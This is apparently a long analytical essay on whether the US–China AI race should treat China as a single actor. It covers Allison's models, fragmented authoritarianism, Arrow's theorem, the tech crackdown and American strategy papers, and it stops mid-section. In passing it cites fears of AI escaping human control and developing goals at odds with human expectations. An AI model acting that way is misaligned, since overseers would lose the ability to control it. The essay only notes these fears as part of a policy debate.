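# Treating China as a Single Actor in Analysis of the US–China AI Race

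## What it means to treat a country as one actor, and how the Chinese state is organised

Western writing on AI strategy often treats the competition between the United States and China as a contest between two players, and assumes that China has one goal, one plan and firm control over its companies and officials. Political scientists call a state a unitary actor when an analyst models it as if it were one person. China has a ruling party of about 100 million members, dozens of ministries, 31 provincial-level governments on the mainland and thousands of AI companies. Specialists disagree about how much an analyst loses by treating all of these as one actor.

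In most versions of the contest, each side is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Some developers expect AGI to speed up its own improvement, so that whoever builds it first pulls away from everyone else. This leads to the idea of an AI race, in which each side fears coming second and so moves faster and takes less care over safety than it would alone. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing such a race to China to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

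People in this debate often say that "China will not slow down." In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) set out the argument in which he usually hears this claim: America must slow AI development before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China won't. The conclusion that America cannot slow down depends on the claim about China, and Thompson noticed that many people in the AI industry defended that claim right after telling him they were not experts on the country.

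On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development and tighter controls on chip exports to China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Some Western readers concluded that China had refused. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, looked beyond the official statements and found more scepticism than refusal. Many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives or doubted that a slowdown could work, but some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed interest in the idea in conversation. Sheehan and Zhuang also point out that the official attacks dealt mostly with what Amodei had written about China and hardly addressed the slowdown itself.

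Then in mid-November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, carried a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In the LessWrong forum post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) cited this alongside the Chinese company Zhipu's ambition to make its next model "fully self-training". A ministry, a Party journal, a circle of policy scholars and a company had all made statements within about two months, and their statements differed. Anyone who says that China will not slow down must mean one of these actors, or believe that someone above them all will decide and the rest will obey.

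### Three claims in one assumption

Treating a country as one actor means assuming three things. First, the state ranks growth, censorship, military strength and safety in one consistent order, so every office would settle a given trade-off the same way. Second, one person, or a group that acts as one, weighs the options and decides. Third, ministries, provinces and companies carry out the decision as the leadership intended.

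Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Suppose Chinese and American leaders agreed to cap the size of the largest AI training runs. Execution fails if the leaders in Beijing intend to comply but a province secretly keeps subsidising its biggest data centre. There is no single decision-maker if the diplomats who signed have no authority over the security services and nobody with that authority has taken a position on the cap. If officials share no ordering of goals, one ministry may interpret the cap strictly and another may interpret it loosely after taking over responsibility. A foreign government would need inspections to deal with the province, a different signatory to bind the security services, and a much more detailed text to constrain the ministries.

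A state can have several goals and still act as a single actor. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan (2025) trace Chinese AI policy to two competing imperatives, control and growth, and find that the balance shifts in cycles with the leadership's view of China's technological and economic position. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the government put economic stimulus first. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, they describe a newly confident leadership promising to create and improve AI laws. One person with stable preferences could do the same, loosening control when behind and tightening it when ahead. Evidence that the state lacks a single set of preferences would have to show two parts of it weighing growth against control differently at the same time.

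### Waltz's units and Allison's three models

The best-known theorist to use the assumption is Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) became a founding text of the neorealist school. He restated its premise in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (1996): states are "unitary actors with a single motive—the wish to survive". Waltz wanted to explain why states in similar positions behave alike despite their internal differences, so he could leave those differences out. He compared states to firms. In a perfectly competitive market, an economist can predict what firms will do without looking inside them, because firms that do anything else lose out. Where a few big firms dominate, the market constrains their behaviour but doesn't determine it, so the economist also needs a theory of the firm. Waltz took this second kind of market as his model for world politics,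 and a race with two leading countries looks a lot like it.

Waltz said his theory can explain a particular state's behaviour only when outside pressure dominates the state's internal disposition, "which seldom happens". "China will not slow down" is a forecast of one government's policy, so forecasters can't use his theory to support it unless they first show that American competition outweighs everything going on inside China. Some analysts believe it does, but that is still a claim about China that they have to argue for.

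Both the habit of treating nations as persons and its most famous critique are older than Waltz's book. Graham Allison made that critique in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), the paper behind his book *Essence of Decision*. He found the habit in scholars as different as Hans Morgenthau and Thomas Schelling, and in newspaper readers too. When a nation did something, they all inferred that it must have had a goal that the action served. Allison called this Model I, in which a nation has one set of goals, one set of perceived alternatives and one estimate of the consequences.

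Allison compared the analyst to someone who watches a chess game on a screen and sees only the moves. At first the watcher assumes there is one player with a plan to win. After several games, the moves might instead suggest a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by routine. Allison called this Model II, or organisational process, and it mainly casts doubt on the claim of faithful execution. The moves might also suggest several players with different aims, who share power over the pieces and bargain over every turn. This is Model III, or bureaucratic politics, and the bargaining often produces results that none of the players intended. It casts doubt on the claims that there is a single decision-maker and a single ordering of goals.

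Allison applied the models to the crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 4 October, as evidence mounted, the committee in charge of American spy flights decided to send a U-2 plane over the western end of the island. The flight that found the missiles took place ten days later. Meanwhile, the State Department feared losing a plane and pressed for safer options such as drones. The Defense Department wanted a uniformed Air Force officer to fly the plane. The CIA replied that intelligence flights were its job and that its own U-2s were better at evading Soviet anti-aircraft missiles. The Air Force won, and its pilots then had to learn to fly the CIA's planes. Kennedy later said that if the photographs had come another week later, he and his advisers would probably have chosen less prudently.

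Allison chose the crisis because it ought to suit Model I, since a handful of men were deciding together under threat of nuclear war. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the book's 1999 edition, the historian Barton Bernstein contends that the new edition neither explains the crisis nor repairs the conceptual problems of the first. The U-2 episode supports a smaller point whether or not Bernstein is right. A unitary model gets the broad outcome right, since the American government looked for the missiles and responded, but it misses the ten-day delay. In AI, where analysts often measure a lead in months, such delays add up.

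Allison thought the Soviet Union, though a one-party state, was no less prone to such things than Washington. Western observers in the 1960s wondered what goal could lead Moscow to build expensive missile defences while it sought better relations with the United States. Allison suggested that no single goal had to explain both, because the Soviet air defence organisation, the PVO, was using its existing budget to carry out its existing mission. He thought this reading was likely but had no inside evidence for it. If it was right, Soviet leaders would have to overrule the PVO before any treaty limiting missile defences could succeed.

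Chinese commentators simplify America in the same way, treating it as one actor. In September 2026 the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, rejected any moratorium on AI while Amodei was asking for a slowdown. Qi Xijia (2026) interviewed experts for the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, and they saw both positions as serving the same aim of containing China.

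### Who is who in Chinese AI policy

Two parallel hierarchies run China, from Beijing down to the townships. The Chinese Communist Party sets the political line and picks the officials, while the government handles administration. Analysts call them the party-state because they overlap so heavily. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, and the small Politburo Standing Committee he leads are at the top. The Party's larger Central Committee issues the most authoritative policy documents. On the government side, the State Council, roughly a cabinet, directs the ministries, and the National People's Congress passes laws.

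Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) calls the belief that Xi decides everything of importance one of the most common misconceptions about Chinese AI policy. Xi does step into details when he cares to, as he did when he cancelled the stock market listing of the finance company Ant Group, but Sheehan found no sign of this in the early AI rules. State media did not credit Xi with directing them, and many provisions came from think tanks and academics. Xi set the overall direction, and nobody would contradict his stated wishes. By 2026, however, Sheehan was telling Thompson that AI had become by far the technology China's leaders care about most, so Xi may well intervene more now.

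Below the leadership, five bodies matter most for the chapters ahead. The right-hand column is an inference from each body's remit and record.

| Body | Main job | What it mostly wants from AI policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Controls online content | AI output that keeps to the Party's line, and companies that disclose how their algorithms work |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy | AI in every industry, as a source of growth |
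| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes and regulates industry | Technical standards, computing power, factories that use AI |
| State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) | Polices competition | Platforms that don't use algorithms to shut out rivals or overcharge customers |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Runs research policy | Strong research, and a say over its ethics |

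The CAC led the first wave of AI regulation. In Sheehan's account, the agency raised its concerns with the Central Committee, drafted the rules once it had approval, and borrowed experts from think tanks under other ministries. It then had those ministries co-sign the rules, which won their support and helped with enforcement. The signatures follow the table fairly closely. The MIIT and the police ministry signed both the rules on recommendation algorithms (software that chooses what each user sees) and the rules on AI-generated media. SAMR signed only the algorithm rules, which cover unfair pricing. The science ministry signed neither. Sheehan describes the agencies as rivals for influence, and scholars who see such bargaining between agencies as central to Chinese politics call the system fragmented authoritarianism.

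His study covered regulation but not industrial promotion, where the economic bodies are strongest. In November 2026, NDRC officials promised to deepen the "AI Plus" plan, which spreads AI across industries, during the 2026–30 five-year plan. Their stated aim was to create new drivers of growth (China Daily, *Use of AI to expand across industries*, 2026). The NDRC was also the lead name on a July plan for international AI cooperation (Global Times, *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development*, 2026). The MIIT had overseen nearly 200 AI standards by August (Xinhua, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026). A foreign official who wants to discuss AI with "China" could therefore reasonably approach any of several bodies.

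Provinces and cities carry out much of what Beijing announces, and they have their own reasons for doing so. In its 2017 national plan, Beijing told them to "forcefully develop new AI industries". In *China's AI Development Trajectory*, Adam Bartley (2025) writes that local governments took this as permission to compete with one another, provided they stayed within Beijing's red lines. In July 2025 Xi publicly criticised both their "reckless investment" in strategic industries and the officials who chase ambitious projects to win promotion.

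Companies are the last layer. The Party chooses the heads of the largest state-owned firms, including the telecoms carriers that build data centres. Private firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent develop many of the best-known models. They need the state's goodwill, but they also have customers, investors and founders with their own aims. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting that showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building AGI.

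### One actor, racing, dangerous

Liang's ambition shows that DeepSeek is racing, but it is often cited as proof that China is. Whether China is one actor, whether it is racing for AGI and whether it is dangerous are separate questions.

Whether China is a single actor and whether it is racing for AGI are separate questions, since a perfectly unified China might not be racing for AGI at all and a divided one might contain several racers. Sheehan told Thompson that American thinking about AI centres on AGI, while China's political leaders see AI as an aid to a huge number of industries, and the AI+ plan fits that description. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Thompson that he takes Chinese companies' talk of AGI more seriously than most observers do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* suggests that Chinese developers are racing hard towards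 other kinds of progress, because of shortages in the industry and Beijing's priorities. People confuse the two questions partly because "Is China racing?" has a single answer only if China is a single actor.

Neither a united leadership nor an interest in AGI is a reliable guide to how dangerous China could be. A united leadership with no interest in AGI could still threaten its neighbours with military uses of ordinary AI, and the 2017 plan did call for closer civil-military integration. A fragmented China could also be dangerous without anyone intending it. For example, according to Chorzempa, Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and expect to rely on American companies' work on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) and security. If the American companies don't solve those problems, the Chinese labs won't have solutions either, even though each lab made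 a sensible business decision.

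## The case for treating China as one actor

American writers on AI strategy seldom argue that China is one actor. They mostly assume it while writing about topics such as chip exports or federal spending, and few of them would deny that China has rival ministries and ambitious provinces. A reader can test how much a text relies on the assumption by asking whether its main argument would still hold if China lacked a single set of preferences, a single decision-maker or faithful execution of decisions.

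### The assumption in American strategy texts, 2021–2026

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which former Google head Eric Schmidt chaired. In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the NSCAI's 2021 final report, the commissioners discussed China's companies, investors and academics as separate groups, but wrote that none of these would worry them if China did not have a "single-party authoritarian regime" that threatened American interests. They thought China had moved faster than the United States because a "constellation of AI plans", reflecting "Beijing's view" of the technology, guided its ministries, universities and companies. This explanation implies that China has a single set of preferences and that these institutions carry out the plans faithfully.

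The commissioners rejected a state-directed economy for America but wanted more coordination. They complained that Washington had only a collection of disparate AI activities and proposed a White House council under the vice president to run technology strategy. If Chinese ministries and companies mostly ignored Beijing's plans, then China's speed had other causes, and this case for an American council is weaker.

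Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument works even if China is not one actor today, provided it can quickly become one. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher conceded that Chinese labs lagged and that American companies had bet far more on AI. But "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", he expected the Chinese Communist Party to build more power stations and computing clusters than America, and to steal the algorithms. He compared China to Google, which looked beaten when ChatGPT appeared but recovered once it concentrated on AI. Google has a chief executive who can reassign its staff, but China would need a single decision-maker to change course in the same way. To outbuild America, it would also need grid companies, chipmakers and provinces to carry out decisions faithfully. The change Aschenbrenner expected resembles what political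 scientists call securitisation, in which a government reclassifies a field as a matter of national security and brings it under closer central control.

Amodei's argument depends more heavily on China having a single decision-maker. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies takes the lead in AI, partly by blocking its rivals' access to chips. The coalition then uses its military superiority as a threat and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive. As more countries join, its worst adversaries end up "better off taking the same bargain" and giving up competition with the democracies. For China to accept, someone in Beijing has to compare the bargain with continued competition, choose one and bind everyone else to the choice.

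The bargain also raises a problem about preferences, because the Chinese public would get new medicines and faster growth while the Party's leaders would give up power. A few paragraphs later, Amodei hopes that uncensored AI will help dissidents undermine repressive governments. In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, Anders Corr (2025) applied the strategy to China in two steps: first offer Beijing AI's benefits in exchange for peace, then defeat its censorship so that citizens can build a democratic movement. Chinese leaders who knew about the second step would have little reason to agree to the first.

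In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan (OpenAI, 2025). It said that one advantage of "CCP-controlled China" was an authoritarian state's "ability to quickly marshal resources", including data, energy and technical talent. It also warned against building critical infrastructure on DeepSeek's models, since the Party could compel the company to manipulate them. Both claims assume that the Party's orders are carried out, but the warning about DeepSeek assumes much less, because a government that couldn't mobilise a whole economy might still be able to force a single company to comply.

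OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain identity fraud and intellectual property theft, and attributed this to the Party's view of American intellectual property. This argument infers a national goal from an outcome, as in Allison's Model I. Weak safety training at a small company would also explain the behaviour.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed in July, with an epigraph from President Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its argument depends less on China acting as one than OpenAI's did. Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the plan objects to Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and so attributes the companies' actions to the country. Its chip proposals, however, aim to keep advanced hardware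 out of "countries of concern" whoever the buyer is. This makes sense if any Chinese buyer might pass chips to the military, whether or not Beijing has a plan for them. The plan even directs a federal testing centre to check whether the Party's line is carried out in Chinese AI models, by evaluating how closely they follow its talking points.

Faithful execution matters most in Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), which argues for tighter chip controls and for action against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. *2028* describes Chinese labs as "under the jurisdiction and control" of the Party. It says that if one of those labs had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself, the Party "would have had first access" to it. For that to happen, officials would have to learn about the model, obtain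 it before its release and pass it to hackers able to use it. *2028* also notes that Chinese labs often publish their models for anyone to download, which would make such a head start short, though it adds that labs now seem to keep their best models private.

One heading in the Anthropic paper reads "How the CCP stays competitive", but much of the evidence beneath it is about companies. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and Chinese labs opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' outputs. Either direction from the Party or the companies' own strong desire for better models would explain this. Anthropic applies the paper's logic to its own customers. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) said that it refuses to serve any company whose majority owners are headquartered in a restricted region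 such as China.

Many of the people who made this claim had something to gain. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American spy agencies in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. People have also used the same picture of a racing China to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted chip sales because of it, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Still, people with an interest in a claim can be right, and there is a serious case for treating China as one actor.

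### What outsiders can see

The first argument for the single-actor model is that every model leaves things out. China's top leaders deliberate in secret, so an analyst who models the bargaining among ministries may only be guessing at more variables. Allison himself had no inside evidence when he attributed Soviet missile defences to the habits of one organisation. A model with one actor and one goal at least makes clear predictions that events can prove wrong. Aschenbrenner admits that he does "not know the intentions of the CCP", and argues instead from the Party's record and what it would be able to do.

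Treating China as one actor is good enough for some purposes. An analyst estimating how much computing power China will have next year can add up the chips of all Chinese buyers without considering how those buyers get along. Forecasts about intentions are different, because an outsider who can't see into the leadership can't know that it is united. Analysts should therefore consider a wider range of forecasts, and a forecast that assumes everyone in Beijing agrees is only one of them.

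Treating China as one actor also doesn't require assuming what that actor wants, and there is public evidence about its goals. Transformer found no mention of AGI in the AI+ plan. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and it has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. An analyst could treat China as one actor and conclude from this evidence that it isn't racing for AGI.

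### Who has the last word

A stronger argument rests on the authority of China's top leader. It starts from the fact that a group can lack consistent preferences even when every member has them. The Marquis de Condorcet described this puzzle in the eighteenth century, and The Strategy Bridge's *Social Choice* presents it in general form. Suppose three factions of equal weight in Beijing must choose by majority whether to race for AGI, spread AI through the economy or restrain it.

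| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technologists | Race | Spread | Restrain |
| Economic planners | Spread | Restrain | Race |
| Security officials | Restrain | Race | Spread |

Each ranking makes sense. The technologists think everything depends on who builds AGI first. The planners want AI in factories and fear that a race would use up the chips and money. The security officials would rather have no powerful AI, but if somebody must build it, they prefer a few closed state labs to chatbots that anyone can use.

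Now the factions vote on the options in pairs, and each vote splits two to one. The technologists and security officials prefer race to spread, the technologists and planners prefer spread to restrain, and the planners and security officials prefer restrain to race. The majority preferences form a cycle, so this "China" has no top preference.

The result depends on the order of voting. If the first vote is between race and spread, race wins and then loses to restrain. If it is between spread and restrain, spread wins and then loses to race. If it is between restrain and race, restrain wins and then loses to spread. The option held back for the last vote always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the policy.

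If one person decides instead, the circle disappears, because that person has a first choice that doesn't depend on the order of the votes. Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in 1951. Any rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options must make one person a dictator if it always gives a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options only by how people rank those two. The unitary-actor assumption therefore fits a state with a dominant leader best, and an analyst has more justification for writing "China wants" than "America wants". Bruce Bueno de Mesquita also based his theory of war, *The War Trap* (1981), on the assumption that a single strong leader dominates the decision to fight.

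Circles are rarer than the example might suggest. Three factions can each rank three options in six ways, and only 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a circle. The circle in the example arises because the security officials put the moderate option last. If they preferred spreading AI to racing, spreading would beat both other options and the factions would have a clear collective choice. A divided leadership can therefore have coherent preferences without a dictator.

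A leader's consistency also helps only with choices that reach the leader. Suppose Xi prefers spreading AI to racing, and racing to restraint. If officials offer him only racing and restraint, he will choose racing, even though he would have preferred to spread AI. Subordinates then control the agenda much as the faction leaders did, by deciding which options he sees. Many disputes never reach him at all. Sheehan found no sign that Xi directed the early AI rules, so Xi's preferences could have settled arguments about their details only through other people's guesses about what he wanted.

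### The power to stop a company

Final authority doesn't guarantee obedience, but people who see China as one actor can cite the crackdown on its technology companies between 2020 and 2022 as evidence that the government is obeyed.

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ant Group, the finance company he controlled, was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. The authorities halted the listing two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 the competition authority, SAMR, fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. That October it fined the food delivery company Meituan 3.44 billion yuan (about $530 million) for similar conduct. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on 30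 June 2021, and within days the CAC opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. Didi left the New York exchange the following year, and the CAC fined it just over 8 billion yuan (well over $1 billion) for breaking data laws.

Alibaba, Meituan and Didi all publicly accepted fines that a large American company might have fought in court for years. Anyone who expects a private Chinese lab to defy Beijing openly has to explain why it would fare better than Ant did.

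But these cases show a power to veto, which is easier to exercise than a power to direct. To stop a listing, officials have to know about it and issue an order, and they can see at once whether the company has complied. To get a company to build the world's best AI model, they have to back the right people and technical approach, find the chips, and work out whether slow progress comes from a hard problem or a lack of effort. According to Anthropic, Beijing began its big semiconductor programmes years before the American export controls and put enormous resources into them, yet Chinese chipmakers still can't produce enough advanced chips. Orders and money haven't been enough, but Anthropic gives American and allied controls much of the credit for the shortfall, so the case doesn't prove that Beijing directs badly.

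The fines are also evidence of earlier disobedience, or at least of earlier neglect. SAMR found that Alibaba had been demanding exclusivity from merchants since 2015, about five years before the state stopped it. It also isn't obvious that one person planned the whole campaign. Financial regulators, SAMR and the CAC each used their own powers, which is what would happen if Xi had ordered everything but might also happen if each agency had noticed that the political mood had turned against the platforms.

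Because vetoing is different from directing, the crackdown supports some American arguments better than others. It supports OpenAI's warning about DeepSeek fairly well, since a state that can ruin a company can probably make it hand over data or alter a product. It gives little support to the claim that the Party can turn the country's talent and energy into a winning AGI project. It also counts against part of the case that China will not slow down, because slowing down mostly means stopping things, such as training runs above a certain size. If China's leaders could halt what would have been the largest listing in history two days before trading, they could probably halt a training run that they knew about, though they might not want to.

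### Planning for the worst

One can also defend the assumption without believing that China is united. Aschenbrenner writes that America must "operate under the assumption" that it will face "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He allows that China's government may be incompetent, or may stifle AI with regulation, but he "wouldn't count on it". Preparing for an effort that never comes would waste some money, but he thinks the survival of the free world is at stake if the effort comes and America isn't ready.

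An example with invented numbers shows why this is a good argument and where it can fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an all-out, coordinated Chinese effort, which would do 100 units of harm to an unprepared America and 30 to a prepared one. Preparing counts as 5 units of harm whether or not the effort comes. Without preparation, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. With preparation, it is 5 + (0.1 × 30) = 8, so America should prepare even though the effort will probably never come.

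That calculation assumes that preparing has no effect on China. If American preparations alarm Beijing and raise the chance of an all-out effort to 30%, the expected loss becomes 5 + (0.3 × 30) = 14, and America would do better not to prepare. With these numbers, preparing stops being worthwhile once it pushes the chance above about 17%.

Nobody knows the real figures, but some anecdotal evidence suggests an effect on China. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting there pointed to the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark about the difficulty facing China's advocates of caution, and it isn't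 evidence that the country's leaders decided to race.

The risk of provoking China depends largely on the kind of preparation. Aschenbrenner's most urgent recommendation, protecting American labs from theft, is unlikely to alarm Beijing much. It also hardly depends on treating China as one actor, because it is useful against a single spy agency as well as a united state. A public drive for military dominance through superintelligence is far more likely to provoke the Chinese effort it is meant to guard against.

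Aschenbrenner also moves from planning to prediction when he calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He expects that by the time both governments take the risks of AGI seriously, they will also see that economic and military dominance is at stake. This is a forecast about how China's leaders would rank safety against power, so it needs evidence about those leaders, not just a pessimistic assumption adopted for the sake of caution.

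A short deadline makes it tempting to skip the search for evidence about how China makes its decisions. In its paper, Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and urges policymakers to act this year. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, lists seven "unfounded assumptions" in that paper, the first being that only actions within this two-year window can decide the competition. If the contest lasts longer, analysts have more time to find that evidence and less reason to commit now to the most alarming guess.

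For some dangers, a divided China is worse than a coordinated one. Someone who fears that a careless lab will lose control of a model, or publish one that helps terrorists build weapons, should worry more about a Chinese government that can't restrain its labs. A divided China is also a problem for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. The threat works best if someone on the other side can call off the project, so a planner who assumes a united China is assuming conditions that favor deterrence.

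## The case for treating China as many actors, and the positions in between

Scholars who object to the single-actor picture usually start from the idea of fragmented authoritarianism. The political scientist Kjeld Erik Brødsgaard traces the term to a 1988 study by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg. China's market reforms had opened its economic ministries to foreign researchers, who could now ask officials how decisions were made and heard a great deal about bargaining. David Lampton and Andrew Mertha later developed the idea.

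*Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton 1992) describes a system in which authority below the very top is "fragmented and disjointed". This is partly because a Chinese province has the same rank as a ministry, so neither can give the other orders. A large project usually needs the consent of several such bodies, and each can block it, so they bargain. The reforms of the 1980s gave local governments money from outside the central budget, and so more to bargain with. The reforms also made leaders less likely to purge officials whose proposals lost, so officials argued harder for what they wanted.

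The model leaves more power at the top than its name suggests. Even in the late 1980s, hardly anyone questioned the top leaders' right to decide whatever they liked. Lieberthal and Lampton compared the model with two older accounts, one that explained Chinese policy by its leaders' preferences and another that saw the country as a set of cells that could ignore Beijing, and found both inadequate. An analyst who adopts their model must stop assuming that orders are carried out faithfully and that ministries rank their goals the same way, but can still believe that one small group makes the final decisions.

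The evidence was also narrow, as they pointed out. They sorted the main Chinese agencies into six clusters, and nearly all the research was on the economic one. No foreign scholar had regular access to serving ministers or anyone above them. When other researchers looked beyond the economic agencies, they found much less bargaining. Jonathan Pollack's chapter on the military offers no sign that reform had spread bargaining there. Melanie Manion studied a policy of retiring elderly officials and found that those at the middle levels of government ignored vague instructions but were more likely to carry out clear ones. Bargaining seems to need something tangible to divide and orders vague enough to leave room for it.

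If that still holds, an analyst should expect a lot of bargaining over data centres, chips and subsidies, but much less over what a chatbot may say about the Party, since the CAC's censorship work is closer to propaganda than to economic planning. The original research offers almost no guidance on military AI, which worries American strategists most.

In *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, Mertha (2009) argued that outsiders had since learned to influence policy in the same way. These "policy entrepreneurs" include journalists, the staff of non-governmental organisations, and officials only marginally involved in an issue. One of his cases is a dam planned at Yangliuhu, near the Dujiangyan irrigation works, which are more than 2,000 years old. While the debate was about developing China's poor west, heritage officials had no standing to take part. Once opponents made it about protecting cultural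 heritage, the Cultural Relics Bureau could join in with the Ministry of Culture's backing, and the authorities eventually dropped the dam.

The public's influence in this case depended on a split within the state. Mertha saw little room for such campaigns on subjects like Taiwan and Tibet. He was also writing three years before Xi took power, when Chinese newspapers had more freedom to investigate scandals than they have had since.

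### Provinces ahead of Beijing

Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, applies this way of thinking to AI. He concludes that in the 2017 national plan Beijing mostly took up local initiatives and gave them national status, contrary to the common reading of the plan as a command from the top that the rest of the country obeyed. Zeng counts 20 AI plans that 14 provinces issued in 2015 and 2016, before the State Council issued its own. All 14 provinces published more plans afterwards, but many of these were relabelled old plans, which let the provinces claim central support for things they were already doing.

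The provinces' targets also didn't match the national one. The State Council wanted China to have a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020. Eleven provinces published their own targets, which totaled 344 billion yuan, with Shanghai's alone at 100 billion. One widely cited estimate put the actual industry in 2019 at 57 billion. In Beijing, the NDRC, the CAC, the MIIT and the science ministry were fighting over who should run AI policy. One commentator saw the national plan as a move in that fight, because it placed the office that would implement it inside the science ministry.

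The excessive targets are good evidence that officials weren't faithfully executing the plan, since no planner would have divided the work this way. But they do little to show that Beijing wasn't leading. Officials who promise more than the plan asks for are clearly paying attention to it, probably because the Party has power over their careers.

Zeng's argument from timing also has a gap. His example of a province acting before Beijing is Guangdong, which announced a plan for intelligent manufacturing in February 2016. That was before the national AI plan of July 2017, but after the State Council had made intelligent manufacturing central to its Made in China 2025 programme in May 2015. This doesn't refute the argument, because Zeng found provincial AI plans going back to 2009. But comparing provincial plans only with the July 2017 plan makes the provinces appear to have led more often than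 they did. Jeffrey Ding, in an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta, also calls the top-down, monolithic reading a myth, but he stresses the role of provinces and cities in implementing AI policy, so his account gives Beijing a larger role than Zeng's does.

In a *Book Review* of Zeng's later *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics*, Ian Forsyth accepts that Chinese AI policy has many sides, but finds Zeng "less persuasive" in arguing that it isn't unified. The distinction is fair, because a state with several goals can still act as a single actor. Zeng's evidence that ministries fight over the mandate is a stronger response to this objection than his evidence of economic motives.

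Zeng also concluded that Western analysts had vastly exaggerated both Beijing's power to coordinate and how far Chinese AI had advanced. The second claim has held up poorly. In spring 2026, Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months. Poor coordination evidently didn't prevent fast progress, and rivalry between companies may have helped.

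Graylin argues for treating China as many actors, and attributes the open publication of Chinese models to each company's own interests rather than a national strategy: Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud services, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted outside developers to build on its models. In Graylin's account, neither the Chinese nor the US government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before January 2025. But Graylin concedes that the Chinese state can still direct these companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake, and that it recently pushed some leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

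Other analysts treat that power as central. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". Graylin and CNAS agree that the Party can override a company, but differ over how much this explains what companies do when it does not intervene.

A more general plea for nuance has the same problem. Transformer quotes Samm Sacks, who wants policymakers to see China as "a complex and pluralistic society with robust internal debate" rather than the "monolithic adversary" Washington tends to see. Sheehan's finding that the first AI rules didn't come as edicts from the top leadership supports her. But a pluralistic society can still have a government that acts as one on the few matters its leaders care about most, and debate before a decision doesn't show whether people obeyed it afterwards.

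### Between command and bargaining

Xi has changed the system that Lieberthal and Lampton described, but scholars disagree about how much. Lim (2021), in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, tested the old model on military-civil fusion, a policy it should explain poorly. Military-civil fusion is Xi's programme to make the armed forces and civilian industry share technology, markets and research. In 2017 Xi set up a central commission to run it and became its chair, whereas his predecessor, Hu Jintao, had failed to create even a body to coordinate between the government and the military.

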